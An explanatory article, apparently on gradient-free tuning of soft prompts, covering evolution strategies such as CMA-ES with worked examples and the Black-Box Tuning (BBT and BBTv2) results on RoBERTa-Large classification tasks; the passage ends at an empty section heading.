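# Evolving soft prompts to steer a language model without gradients

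## Soft prompts and search without gradients

A large language model is a neural network that computes, one step at a time, how likely each possible next piece of text is. People usually steer it with a prompt, which is text, such as an instruction or a few worked examples, placed before the main input. A soft prompt serves the same purpose, but it is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that enters the model where the representations of words would normally go. These vectors need not correspond to any words.

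The usual way to find good values for a soft prompt's numbers is to compute how the model's error would change with each number and adjust them accordingly. Evolutionary search instead makes random variants of a soft prompt, runs the model with each one, scores the outputs, and builds the next round of variants from those that scored well. The model is frozen throughout, meaning that its weights (the numbers produced by training) don't change.

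### From text to vectors

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up that number in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers learned in training. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the input to the first layer as a matrix of *n* rows for a text of *n* tokens.

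After the look-up, the layers receive only vectors, and they don't check whether those vectors came from the table. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for vLLM, a program that runs open models, also states that a model can process vectors from outside its vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens supplies 50,000 points in a *d*-dimensional space, and a soft-prompt vector can be anywhere in that space, including far from any of those points.

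A soft prompt of *n* vectors is a block of *n* rows, each of width *d*, stacked on top of the rows for the text. With three soft vectors and a five-token question, the first layer receives eight rows and processes them all in the same way. The search must choose *n* × *d* values. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) used fifty vectors of width 1,024 with a model called RoBERTa-Large, which gives 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 values. This is far fewer than the model's hundreds of millions of weights, but still a very large number to search by trial and error.

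### How the vectors reach the output

The rows influence one another through attention, which moves information between positions in a sequence in a transformer, the standard design for language models. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every available key, divides by the square root of the key's width, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this form, writes it as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it, so a soft prompt at the front is available to every token that follows.

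How much difference do the extra rows make? He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rearranged the formula to answer that. With added vectors in front, the output of an attention head at one position is

(1 − λ) × (attention over the text alone) + λ × (attention over the added vectors alone)

where λ is the share of the total attention weight that goes to the added vectors. Suppose two text tokens have scores of 1 and 3 before the weights are scaled to add up to one, and a single soft vector has a score of 4. Then λ is 4/8, or one half. Without the soft vector the two tokens would carry weights of 0.25 and 0.75. With it they carry 0.125 and 0.375, and the soft vector's value supplies the other half of the output.

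The second token still counts three times as much as the first. Within one head of one layer, the added vector reduces the text tokens' share of attention and adds its own content to the output, but it cannot change the text tokens' weights relative to one another. The next layer computes new queries and keys from the altered output, so the effects compound. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention in deep language models with vectors added in this way in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, and found that the pattern over the text had changed considerably.

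The model's weights stay frozen, and the same matrices compute keys and values for both words and soft vectors. In a left-to-right model, the soft vectors come first and cannot attend to the text after them, so their keys and values at each layer are the same for every input.

### What the search tries to maximise

Write *p* for the soft prompt, *x* for an input, M for the frozen model, ⊕ for joining two sequences of vectors, and F for the fitness, the score that tells the search how good an output is. The aim is to find

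p* = argmax over p of E[ F( M(p ⊕ embed(x)) ) ]

or in words, the soft prompt whose outputs score highest on average. F may also depend on *x*, as it must when each question has its own right answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, use the inner part of this expression to describe steering models of 70 billion parameters or more with about 32,000 evolved numbers. Where a source minimises a loss, as Sun and colleagues do, the problem is the same with the sign reversed.

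The average, E, is taken over both the random choice of input and the randomness in the model's output. A model that samples its tokens at random can give a good answer and then a bad one to the same question under the same prompt. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, include both in their formula for mathematics problems, where fitness is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so a search has to estimate it from a limited sample of inputs and outputs, and the prompt that scores best on that sample may have done so partly by luck.

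### Soft prompts trained with gradients

The gradient of a loss lists, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. For the 51,200-coordinate prompt above, the gradient has 51,200 entries. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass through the network, starting from the loss and applying the chain rule layer by layer. The optimiser then adjusts each coordinate slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the process repeats.

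Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts in this way and called the method prompt tuning. They used T5, a family of Google models that treat every task as turning input text into output text, and tested it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. They trained a separate soft prompt for each task, usually 100 vectors long, for 30,000 steps. On small models, prompt tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

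Size helped in other ways too. Most of the models needed more than one vector to do well and gained little beyond twenty, but the largest did well with just one. On smaller models, prompts that started as random numbers did worse than those that started as embeddings of common words or of the task's answer labels. On the largest model, this difference disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to tune few numbers, but the results come from tasks where the right output is mostly a label or a short phrase. They provide little evidence about steering the style or content of long, open-ended text.

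A few months earlier, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) had introduced a similar method that also puts tunable vectors in front of the text, but at every layer. The keys and values at those positions are free parameters, whereas a soft prompt supplies only the input vectors and the frozen layers compute the rest. Li and Liang compared the two on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by having it turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. Full prefix tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references. Ten vectors at the input alone scored 62.2, and one vector scored 48.1. They concluded that tuning only the embedding layer is not expressive enough.

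That seems to conflict with the T5 results. Scale is a plausible reason, since the GPT-2 model had 345 million parameters, but the tasks also differed and neither study isolates the cause. Wang and colleagues later found that, on recent models, prefix tuning consistently performed worse than LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. This literature also uses terms loosely. For example, Xu and colleagues use "prefix" and "soft prompt" interchangeably for vectors at the input only.

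### When gradients are missing or expensive

The most obvious obstacle to using gradients is access. A company that hosts a model typically returns only its output and doesn't offer the backward pass needed to compute gradients. Sun and colleagues proposed score-only tuning for this situation, assuming the service would at least accept vectors as input. Many services accept only text, so they require a further workaround.

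Memory is the second obstacle. Tuning 51,200 numbers takes far less storage than tuning billions, but computing their gradients still takes a lot of memory. A soft prompt sits at the very start of the computation, so the backward pass has to cross every frozen layer to reach it, as *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) illustrates. The computer must hold intermediate results from the forward pass to do this. *FZOO* (2025) puts the memory for fully fine-tuning OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, at 633 GB, more than ten times what running it takes. Methods that tune fewer numbers reduce that figure, but they still need the backward pass.

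*ZOMP* (2026) offers a more direct comparison because it tuned the same family of prompts with and without gradients. Its model matched images with captions and took prompts at several layers, so the figures are only a rough guide to soft prompts in a language model. Tuning using only scores peaked at 1.31 GiB of memory, compared with 15.52 GiB with gradients. It also found worse prompts, which ranked the correct match first 46.37% of the time, compared with 51.54% with gradients.

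Some scores, such as accuracy, have no usable slope. A small change to a soft vector usually leaves the number of correct answers the same. When an answer does flip, the count jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Generated text raises a related problem because the model picks discrete tokens, and *PromptEmbedder* (2026) notes that this step breaks the flow of gradients. A person's rating or the result of running a program also has no derivative with respect to the prompt.

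This last reason is weaker than it looks, because a score that cannot be differentiated does not by itself force anyone to give up gradients. Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts with gradients using only a right-or-wrong score. Their method draws several answers to the same problem and adjusts the prompt to make the answers that beat the group's average more probable. It differentiates the probability the model assigned to each answer, which is a smooth function of the prompt, and uses the score only as a multiplier. A lack of access does force people to work without gradients, and a shortage of memory may do so too.

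### What a score-only search does instead

Without gradients, an optimiser can still try a candidate and see its score. Methods that rely only on these scores are called derivative-free, black-box or zeroth-order optimisation, among other names. According to Sun and colleagues, most of them repeatedly sample some candidates, evaluate them, and use the results to decide where to sample next.

Evolution is one way to run that loop, and estimating the missing gradient is another. In the simplest form of gradient estimation, the optimiser adds a small step μ*u* in a random direction *u* to the current prompt *p*. It then computes [f(p + μu) − f(p)]/μ, where *f* is the score, to approximate the slope in that direction. Averaging many such directions, each multiplied by its slope, gives a rough uphill direction for the whole prompt. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) applies this method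 to the embeddings of a prompt that contains worked examples. It perturbs the embeddings at random, measures how the model's confidence on the examples changes, and uses those changes to update the embeddings, all with forward passes only.

Either way, each evaluation yields only one number for the whole prompt and doesn't show which coordinates helped, whereas a backward pass yields a separate slope for each of the 51,200 coordinates. Having less information slows progress. *FZOO* reports that an earlier gradient-estimating method often took about twenty times as long to converge as a standard gradient optimiser when tuning the weights of RoBERTa-Large. To address this for soft prompts, Sun and colleagues searched a much smaller random subspace instead of the full 51,200 dimensions.

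### Evolving vectors and evolving wording

Evolution can also work on the prompt's text. In *EvoPrompt* (2023), by Guo, Wang and colleagues, a language model combines and rewrites human-readable instructions, and the search keeps those that score best on a development set.

A search over text prompts moves in discrete steps, because there is no word one per cent of the way from "summarise" to "translate", and each variant has to remain sensible text. Soft prompts are vectors, so a search can change them by any amount in any direction, and the average of two soft prompts is itself a valid soft prompt. Text prompts, however, are readable and work with any service that accepts text.

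Soft prompts also offer more options than text prompts. Every text prompt is equivalent to a soft prompt made of its tokens' embeddings, so the best soft prompt of a given length must score at least as well as the best text prompt of that length. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can do strictly better. The researchers trained small networks to predict coin flips, then looked for a six-step prefix that would adapt them to one particular biased coin. With two possible tokens, there are only 64 text prefixes of that length. They tried them all, and a soft prompt of six vectors beat the best one. They found that soft prompt with gradients, so it remains open whether an evolutionary search would also find one that beats every text prefix.

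Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best text prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof covers only worst cases among text prompts, so it does not show whether searching over vectors is easier.

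## How an evolution strategy improves a prompt vector

An evolution strategy (ES) samples random variations around a current solution and moves towards the ones that score best. Students at the Technical University of Berlin invented it in the 1960s for physical experiments, where they could measure a result but had no formula to differentiate. Someone who can see only a model's scores is in much the same position. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, trace the method's first real success to June 1964, when it adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow and outperformed two methods from numerical mathematics.

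For a soft prompt, the ES treats the whole block of vectors as one list of *D* numbers, 51,200 in the RoBERTa-Large example. Write *p* for the current prompt and f(p) for its loss, so that lower is better. One generation then has six steps:

1. Sample *q* variants, p_i = p + σu_i. Each coordinate of u_i is a random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, and σ is the step size.
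2. Run the frozen model with each variant in front of the inputs.
3. Score the outputs.
4. Select the best *k* variants.
5. Recombine them, usually by averaging, to get the new *p*.
6. Adjust σ.

### One generation by hand

Suppose the prompt vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the loss is (x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 2)², which is lowest at (1, 2). The search uses only loss values, not this formula. It starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 5, and draws four variants.

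| Variant | Loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 1.25 | 2 |
| (−1, 0.2) | 7.24 | 4 |
| (0.8, −0.3) | 5.33 | 3 |
| (0.1, 1.4) | 1.17 | 1 |

Averaging the best two gives (0.3, 1.2), with a loss of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. After four evaluations, the loss has fallen from 5 to 1.13, and the average has a lower loss than either of the two variants.

Splitting each step into a part toward the optimum and a sideways part shows why. The step to (0.5, 1.0) goes 1.12 units straight toward the optimum. The step to (0.1, 1.4) goes 1.30 units toward it but also 0.54 units sideways. Their average goes 1.21 units toward it and 0.27 sideways. Selection favours variants that moved toward the optimum, so those parts of their steps point the same way, while the sideways parts are mostly random and partly cancel. Beyer and Schwefel call this genetic repair, and averaging *k* variants can shrink the sideways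 part by a factor of up to √k.

The effect depends on the loss being fairly smooth in the region the variants cover. Averaging two good soft prompts from different regions can produce a bad one. Sampling all the variants around one centre makes that less likely, if the step size is sensible.

### One parent, one variant

The simplest ES to set its own step size is the (1+1)-ES, so called because one current solution competes with one new variant. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) credits three groups with inventing it independently. In the version that Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018), in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*, analyse, each iteration draws p′ = p + σu and then applies one of two updates:

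- If f(p′) ≤ f(p), set p ← p′ and σ ← σα.
- Otherwise, keep p and set σ ← σα^(−1/4).

Here α is a constant greater than one. With α = 1.5, a success lengthens the step by half and a failure shortens it by about 10%. One success and four failures cancel exactly, so the step size settles where about one variant in five succeeds, which is why this is called the one-fifth success rule.

Aiming for more successes can slow the search, because very small steps on a smooth loss succeed about half the time but each achieve almost nothing. Very large steps nearly always overshoot. The search progresses well only with step sizes between these extremes, and the best range changes as it approaches the optimum. Beyer and Schwefel show a ten-coordinate search with a fixed step size that improves quickly at first and then almost stops, because steps that suited the early search are far too long later on.

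Ingo Rechenberg, one of the inventors of evolution strategies, chose one fifth as a compromise between the best success rates for two simple mathematical landscapes, and nobody derived it for language models. He calculated that the best rate was about 0.27 for a round bowl and 0.184 for a narrow corridor.

Akimoto and colleagues proved that, on the round bowl, each halving of the distance to the optimum takes about the same number of evaluations, and that this number grows in proportion to *D*. A prompt with twice as many coordinates therefore needs about twice as many model runs for the same improvement, even on the easiest possible landscape.

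### Letting the step size evolve too

A population ES can tune its step size without counting successes. In a self-adaptive ES, every variant gets its own step size, and selection acts on the pair. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, use this form on soft prompts:

σ_i = σ · exp(δ_i/τ), with δ_i a standard normal random number

p_i = p + σ_i u_i

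p ← average of the best *k* prompts, and σ ← average of their *k* step sizes

Suppose the four variants in the worked example had step sizes of 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.3. The first and fourth survive, so the next generation starts from (0.3, 1.2) with σ = 1.2. The algorithm must change the step size (first line) before using it (second line), because otherwise the variant's score would contain no information about the new step size. The exponential keeps the step size positive and changes it proportionally rather than by a fixed amount, which suits a search that needs smaller and smaller steps.

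The damping constant τ controls how quickly step sizes can change. The usual setting is √(2D), or 320 for 51,200 coordinates. With this setting, a typical variant's step size differs from its parent's by 0.3%. Cai and colleagues consider this rate of change too slow for prompts.

This ES also discards the current prompt after each generation, even if every variant is worse, so that a good prompt with a badly chosen step size can't stay in place indefinitely. This works only if the ES generates enough variants for each survivor. Beyer and Schwefel's argument calls for at least five if about one variant in five succeeds. With fewer, selection favours small, safe steps and the step size shrinks too soon. Even with enough variants, the ES tests each step size over a single generation, so the search can settle on steps that bring immediate improvement and then get stuck.

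### Learning which directions to vary together

Both methods so far spread their variants equally in all directions. This is inefficient if the loss surface has a long, narrow valley, because a step short enough to stay inside the valley makes little progress along it. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns a covariance matrix *C*, which records how far to vary each coordinate and which coordinates to vary together. Its variants can therefore spread farther along the valley than across it.

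Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the full algorithm. Each generation samples p_i = p + σy_i, where y_i comes from a normal distribution with covariance *C*, and ranks the variants by loss. With ⟨y⟩ for the weighted average of the best *k* steps, the new centre is

p ← p + σ⟨y⟩, where ⟨y⟩ = Σ w_i y_i

The weights w_i add up to one and are usually larger for better ranks. The step size depends on a running record of recent movement, the path *s*:

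s ← (1 − c_σ)s + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ)k_eff) · C^(−1/2)⟨y⟩

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖s‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The constant c_σ sets how quickly old steps lose weight in the path, d_σ damps changes in σ, and k_eff = 1/Σw_i² is the effective number of survivors. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching, so that steps in different directions are comparable. The second line compares the path's length with the average length that random, unrelated steps would produce. If successive steps keep pointing the same way, the path is long and σ grows, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same ground. σ shrinks when the steps cancel out and leave the path short.

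The covariance matrix has a path of its own, *r*:

r ← (1 − c_c)r + √(c_c(2 − c_c)k_eff) · ⟨y⟩

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁rrᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

The last term stretches the cloud along the steps that just succeeded. It loses each step's sign, because yyᵀ is the same for a step and its exact opposite. The path term, rrᵀ, restores that information by favouring directions in which the search has moved consistently for several generations. Hansen's current default also gives the worst variants negative weights in the matrix update, which narrows the cloud along their steps. It also includes a safeguard against stretching the cloud too quickly.

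In the worked example, σ = 1, *C* starts as the identity matrix, the weights are equal and the constants come from Hansen's formulas. The step-size path then has length 1.45. Random steps would give 1.25 on average, so σ rises by about 5%. Without the negative weights, the variance of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.82, the variance of x₂ rises from 1 to 1.26, and their covariance rises from 0 to 0.11. The next cloud is longer in the x₂ direction and tilted so that the two coordinates tend to rise together. Both changes are correct, since the optimum is further away in x₂ than in x₁ and lies up and to the right.

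The matrix generally cannot change much faster than this, because the strategy must estimate about D²/2 separate entries from a handful of survivors per generation. Hansen's learning rates c₁ and c_μ shrink roughly as 1/D².

### Scores that can rank near misses

The self-adaptive ES and CMA-ES use the losses only to rank the variants. Multiplying every loss by 100, or taking its square root, would leave the worked example unchanged. This makes the search easy to set up because the scale of the score doesn't need calibrating. However, a tie between two variants provides no information about which is better.

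Accuracy produces many ties, because with 32 training examples it can take only 33 values. Suppose the right label for a film review is "great" and the model must choose between "great" and "terrible". One prompt gives "great" a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.45. The model chooses "terrible" both times, so accuracy scores the prompts equally. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, gives losses of 1.20 and 0.80, so it ranks the second prompt as better. Sun and colleagues found that cross-entropy worked much better than accuracy in their search.

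Small details of the algorithm determine how it responds to a tie. The (1+1)-ES above counts a tie as a success, so when all variants score the same, it accepts every one and keeps lengthening its steps. If it required a strict improvement, it would reject every one and shrink its steps until it stopped moving. Hansen advises stopping the run and reconsidering the objective when the score is flat.

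A graded loss can mislead in other ways. Cai and colleagues point out that cross-entropy usually compares only the candidate labels. If the model gives the correct label, "great", a probability of 0.002 and "terrible" 0.001, the correct label is twice as likely as the wrong one, but the model would almost certainly write something else. They added a penalty, −β log(total probability of the labels), to the loss. On film reviews, this raised the test accuracy of one self-adaptive ES from 86.8% to 90.4%, although that result is for the best β they tried.

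For open-ended behaviour there may be no right token whose probability the search can read. One alternative is to combine a graded measure with a pass/fail requirement. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, did this for a robot-control model, using CMA-ES to tune between 8 and 384 adapter weights (not a soft prompt) so that the robot carried objects higher. The fitness was

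average height score over successful attempts − β · max(0, 0.9 − success rate)

Above 90% success, the score depended only on height. Below that, each further failure lowered the score, so it still separated slightly unreliable candidates from hopeless ones. With 256 weights, the robot carried objects at least 120 mm higher on the two training tasks and succeeded 92% of the time. On the suite's other eight tasks, which the score didn't cover, the success rate fell from 96% to 24%.

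### When the same prompt gets different scores

A probability read directly from the model is the same each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. Sun and colleagues also put all their training examples into a single batch, so every candidate was scored on the same examples and the loss had no randomness. Sampled text, by contrast, varies from run to run, so the ES may select a variant that was merely lucky.

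The effect is large for pass/fail scores. If two prompts have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and each is tested on ten independent samples, the worse prompt scores higher about 25% of the time and ties another 16% of the time. With 100 samples each, it scores higher only about 7% of the time. Repeated evaluation therefore reduces misrankings, but halving the random error takes four times as many runs.

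Tcheng and Zhu averaged five attempts on each of two tasks for every candidate, or 240 attempts per generation of 24 candidates. Ten attempts per candidate is still a small sample. A candidate whose attempts each succeed independently with probability 0.9 will fall below the 90% threshold by chance about a quarter of the time.

A median helps when the noise consists of occasional extreme values. If a rater gives five samples 7, 7, 8, 8 and 1, the mean is 6.2 but the median is 7. However, a median ignores rare failures, which may be what the search should eliminate. It also works poorly for pass/fail scores, since three passes out of five and five out of five have the same median. Tcheng and Zhu kept the mean and capped each attempt's height score, which limits outliers without discarding the failures.

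Testing every variant in a generation on the same questions removes another source of error. If one variant got easier questions than another, their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the prompts. Using the same questions requires no extra computation, but the search can overfit to them. Changing the questions between generations reduces this risk, and a final test on separate questions shows how much of the improvement carries over to new ones.

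Noise also affects the algorithms differently. A (1+1)-ES that stores its current prompt's score can keep rejecting better prompts if that score was too high by chance, so it should periodically score the prompt again. A population ES that discards its parents loses a lucky prompt after one generation, and averaging several survivors reduces that prompt's influence. Hansen notes that the path-based rule in CMA-ES fails to find good step sizes on very noisy functions. His options for noisy problems include a larger population, smaller moves of the centre for the same spread of variants, and slower learning of the covariance matrix.

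### Ranking candidates or estimating a gradient

An optimiser can instead use the same scores to estimate a gradient by finite differences, the method introduced earlier. With *K* random directions, the estimate and the update are:

ĝ = (1/K) Σ {[f(p + μu_i) − f(p)]/μ} u_i

p ← p − ηĝ

Here μ is the small test distance and η is the learning rate. Both approaches use only scores, but an ES like the one in the worked example depends only on which variants scored better, while a finite-difference method also depends on the size of the differences.

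The four variants from the worked example show what that adds when treated as test steps from (0, 0) with μ = 1, which is cruder than normal practice. The losses change by −3.75, +2.24, +0.33 and −3.83, and the formula gives an estimated gradient of (−1.06, −2.19). The true gradient is (−2, −4), so the estimate has almost the same direction and about half the length. The worst variant, (−1, 0.2), which the ES discarded, improves the estimate because its high loss is evidence for moving the opposite way.

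However, the method needs a well-chosen learning rate. With η = 0.5 the loss drops to 1.04, slightly lower than with the ES, but with η = 0.1 it drops only to 3.97. Rescaling the loss would change the best η but would not affect the ES, which uses only the ranking of the scores. A single extreme score can also dominate the estimated gradient, but in the ES it has no more influence than any other score that ranks first or last.

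Noise matters most when μ is small. If each score has a random error of 0.05 and μ is 0.01, the error in one measured slope is about 7, which could easily be larger than the true slope. A larger μ reduces this error but makes the measurement less sensitive to the local shape of the loss. An ES has a milder version of the same trade-off, because reducing σ shrinks the real differences between the variants' scores but not the noise.

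Cai and colleagues compared an ES to a finite-difference method on seven language-understanding tasks, using RoBERTa-Large, 16 training examples per class and 5,000 evaluations per run. With plain cross-entropy, a standard self-adaptive ES scored higher on four tasks and lower on three. With their label-probability penalty and a faster-adapting step size, the ES scored higher on all seven, though by less than half a point on two. They attribute its advantage to the adaptive step size, since the finite-difference method followed a preset learning-rate schedule.

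## Searching tens of thousands of dimensions

The covariance matrix that CMA-ES learns has one entry for every pair of coordinates. For the 51,200-coordinate prompt, that is 51,200 × 51,200, or about 2.6 billion entries. A search over 500 coordinates needs only 250,000.

A large computer can store the matrix's 2.6 billion entries, but a search can't estimate them well. The matrix is symmetric, so about 1.3 billion entries are distinct, and the experiments below provide only 5,000 to 20,000 scores to estimate them from.

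High dimensionality is a problem even for strategies that don't use a matrix. *Hyper-ES* (2026), a paper on evolving a model's weights, notes that a random step in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to any useful direction. In D dimensions, the part of a random step that lies along a given direction is typically 1/√D of the step's length, which is 4.5% for 500 dimensions and 0.44% for 51,200.

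Yet evolution strategies have worked in much larger spaces. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how Qiu and colleagues ran one directly on billions of weights. A large space need not slow the search, because a sideways step does no harm if the loss is flat in that direction. If the loss depended on only 500 of the 51,200 directions, moves along the other 50,700 would leave every score unchanged, and the search would progress about as fast as in 500 dimensions. *Neural Thickets* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for weights, based on evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning.

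### Counting the directions that matter

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the number of independent directions that matter for it. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) estimates this number by training only within a random subspace and raising the subspace's dimension until the result is good enough.

Suppose a prompt had three coordinates and every point on some straight line solved the task. A search confined to a random line would almost certainly miss the solutions, but a random plane would almost certainly cross them, so searching two dimensions would be enough. The more solutions a task has, the smaller a random subspace can be and still contain one.

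*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) applied this method to language models. It found that BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, needed only 1,861 dimensions to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing (cited in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, 2023). RoBERTa needed only a few hundred dimensions on some tasks.

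These figures are for weights, not prompts, and for reaching only 90% of full performance. They also come from training with gradients, so a subspace may contain a good solution that a search using only scores would struggle to find.

### Black-Box Tuning

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to soft prompts in 2022 and called the method Black-Box Tuning (BBT). It writes the prompt as

p = p₀ + Az

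where p₀ is a starting prompt, *z* is a list of 500 numbers, and *A* is a matrix with 51,200 rows and 500 columns. BBT fills *A* with random numbers once and never changes it. Usually p₀ consists of the embeddings of fifty random vocabulary tokens. CMA-ES searches over *z* alone, as follows:

1. It proposes 20 variants of *z*.
2. BBT multiplies each variant by *A* and adds p₀, which gives 20 full prompts.
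3. The frozen model processes all the training examples with each prompt, and BBT computes the cross-entropy.
4. CMA-ES ranks the variants and updates its centre, its step size and its 500 × 500 covariance matrix.

The default budget of 8,000 model calls allows 400 generations, with one call for each prompt's full batch of examples.

A small example has a three-coordinate prompt, p₀ = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and a matrix *A* with rows (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (0.5, 1). If the search tries z = (0.1, 0.2), then Az = (0.1, 0.3, 0.25), and adding this to p₀ gives the new prompt (0.3, 0.2, 0.65). The two numbers in *z* change all three coordinates, but only in the combinations that *A* allows. Similarly, changing one entry of BBT's *z* shifts all 51,200 prompt values in fixed proportions. The search can't reach the vast majority of prompts, so the method relies on a good one being among those it can reach.

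Sun and colleagues tested BBT on RoBERTa-Large with seven classification tasks, using 16 training examples per class and another 16 per class for development. These are the average scores:

| Method | Ordinary start | Prompt pretrained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template, no tuning | 62.56 | – |
| Prompt tuning with gradients | 63.46 | 74.42 |
| BBT | 73.01 | 83.90 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 78.88 | – |

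BBT scored nearly ten points higher than gradient prompt tuning from the same start, which is surprising because it receives much less information. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfitted the few training examples, while the evolutionary search explored more widely.

The gradient baseline may also have been badly tuned. On film reviews it scored 68.23%, well below the hand-written template's 79.82%, which required no tuning. In a separate comparison, with 64 examples per class and a higher learning rate, gradient descent reduced the training loss faster than CMA-ES. On the development examples, it did slightly worse than CMA-ES on film reviews but better on news topics. These results are only weak evidence that evolution finds better prompts than gradient descent.

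The 83.90 doesn't show that BBT beats full fine-tuning on equal terms, because BBT had a head start that the fully fine-tuned model lacked. For the three tasks that compare pairs of sentences, p₀ was a prompt that Sun and colleagues had already trained with gradients on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists 392,702 training examples for MNLI. One of the three tasks, SNLI, tests nearly the same skill, and BBT's accuracy on it rose from 46.58% to 83.83% with this prompt.

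Even BBT's seven-task average of 73.01 relied on extra calls for one task. *BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original experiment gave BBT 20,000 calls on DBPedia, which has 14 categories, instead of the usual 8,000. With 8,000 calls, its DBPedia score falls from 87.80 to 79.99 and the seven-task average falls to 71.90.

### Which settings mattered

Sun and colleagues varied BBT's settings one at a time on film reviews and news topics, using 64 examples per class. Hinge loss, which penalises a wrong label whenever its score comes too close to the right label's, did almost as well as cross-entropy, and both worked far better than accuracy as the search objective.

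Of the subspaces tested, with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 dimensions, the best size was 200 for film reviews and 500 for news topics. A subspace of 100 dimensions tended to miss good solutions, while one of 1,000 could generalise poorly. *BBTv2* later tested 10 to 1,000 dimensions and found that larger subspaces generally helped, but that the gains were small beyond 100. The best size evidently depends on the task and can't be determined from the model in advance.

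CMA-ES chooses the same 500 entries of *z* whatever the prompt length, but in a longer prompt those entries control more vectors. Among lengths of 10, 20, 50 and 100, shorter prompts fitted the training examples faster, but 50 gave the best development accuracy on both tasks.

The distribution of the random numbers in *A* also mattered. The search progressed faster with a uniform distribution than with a bell curve of variance 1/500, and it didn't work at all with a bell curve of variance 1. These matrices all produce random subspaces of the same size, so the difference comes from how far a typical change in *z* moves the prompt.

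### Prompts at every layer

*BBTv2* addresses BBT's slow progress on tasks with many labels and its weak results on sentence pairs. Like prefix tuning, it puts tunable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. RoBERTa-Large has 24 layers, so 50 vectors per layer come to about 1.2 million values. Each layer has its own random matrix and its own 500-number *z*, so there are 12,000 values to search.

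Sun and colleagues first tried one random matrix covering all the layers, but this didn't work. They then gave each layer a separate CMA-ES and ran one generation per layer, from the bottom layer to the top, before starting again at the bottom. With 20 variants per generation, 8,000 calls allow about 17 generations per layer.

The argument for splitting the problem up relies on the model's residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. The final state is therefore the input plus a contribution from every layer, and the method treats these contributions as independent problems. They are only approximately independent, because the tenth layer's contribution depends on what the first nine layers pass to it, so a change near the bottom can alter which prompt is best near the top. Returning to each layer repeatedly gives the search a chance to adjust.

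They also changed how they scale the random numbers in *A*. Each coordinate of Az is a sum of *d* random products, so its typical size is √d · σ_A · σ_z, where σ_A and σ_z are the spreads of the entries of *A* and *z*. Setting this equal to σ_e, the spread of the model's own word embeddings, gives

σ_A = σ_e / (√d · σ_z)

so that the search starts with vectors of about the size the model is used to. The full method multiplies this by an adjustable constant, and for the upper layers it uses the spread of the hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) instead of the embeddings. The original uniform distribution happened to suit RoBERTa. With two other models, BERT and BART, it led to 100% accuracy on the film-review training examples but little improvement on the development set. The new scaling generalised much better.

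*BBTv2* averaged 79.01 on the seven tasks without a pretrained prompt, against 71.90 for BBT with the same budget and 78.88 for full fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain over BBT came from the harder tasks. Scores rose from 79.99 to 93.64 on DBPedia and from 46.58 to 57.27 on SNLI, but by less than a point on film reviews. *BBTv2* needs deeper access to the model than BBT does, because the service running the model has to accept vectors at every layer.

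### Learning the subspace in advance

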